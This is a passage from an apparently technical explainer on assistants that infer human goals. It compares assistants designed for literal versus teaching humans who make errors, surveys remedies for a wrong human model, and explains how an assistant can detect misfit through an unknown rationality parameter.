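The assistant that expects a literal human with errors has the highest minimum success rate, although it fails a quarter of the time with a perfect teacher. The assistant that expects a teacher with errors has the smallest maximum shortfall and a slightly better average than any other. If the human makes errors but could be either literal or a teacher, the assistant that expects a literal human is better only when the probability that she is literal exceeds about 74%. Choosing an assistant for its minimum success rate therefore sacrifices a lot of success unless the human who is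 hardest to help is also the most likely one.

This kind of comparison requires solving one game per human model and testing every pair. With eight models, as in the Minecraft study, that means eight training runs and 64 pairings. The comparison also includes only assistants designed for a single human model. A plan that suits several models, such as starting with an ingredient that every recipe needs, may work better than any of these assistants.

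Other remedies rely less on the human model. The assistant that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues designed learns its replies from the reward, so it needs no human model, but many assistants never observe the reward. Skalse and Abate recommend combining behaviour with other sources of data, checking the learned reward carefully, and planning for the possibility that it is wrong. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots that are easier to teach, which may mean simpler ones.

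An assistant can also watch for signs that its model doesn't fit. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that a robot would typically lose confidence and hold back after seeing an action very unlikely under every goal. Treating β as unknown has a similar effect. If someone presses each of two switches twice, her choices are about 1,400 times as likely under β = 0 as under β = 5, whichever appliance she wants, so the assistant learns almost nothing about θ and has reason to ask. But the cook who confuses the switches gives no such warning, because her mistake is consistent.
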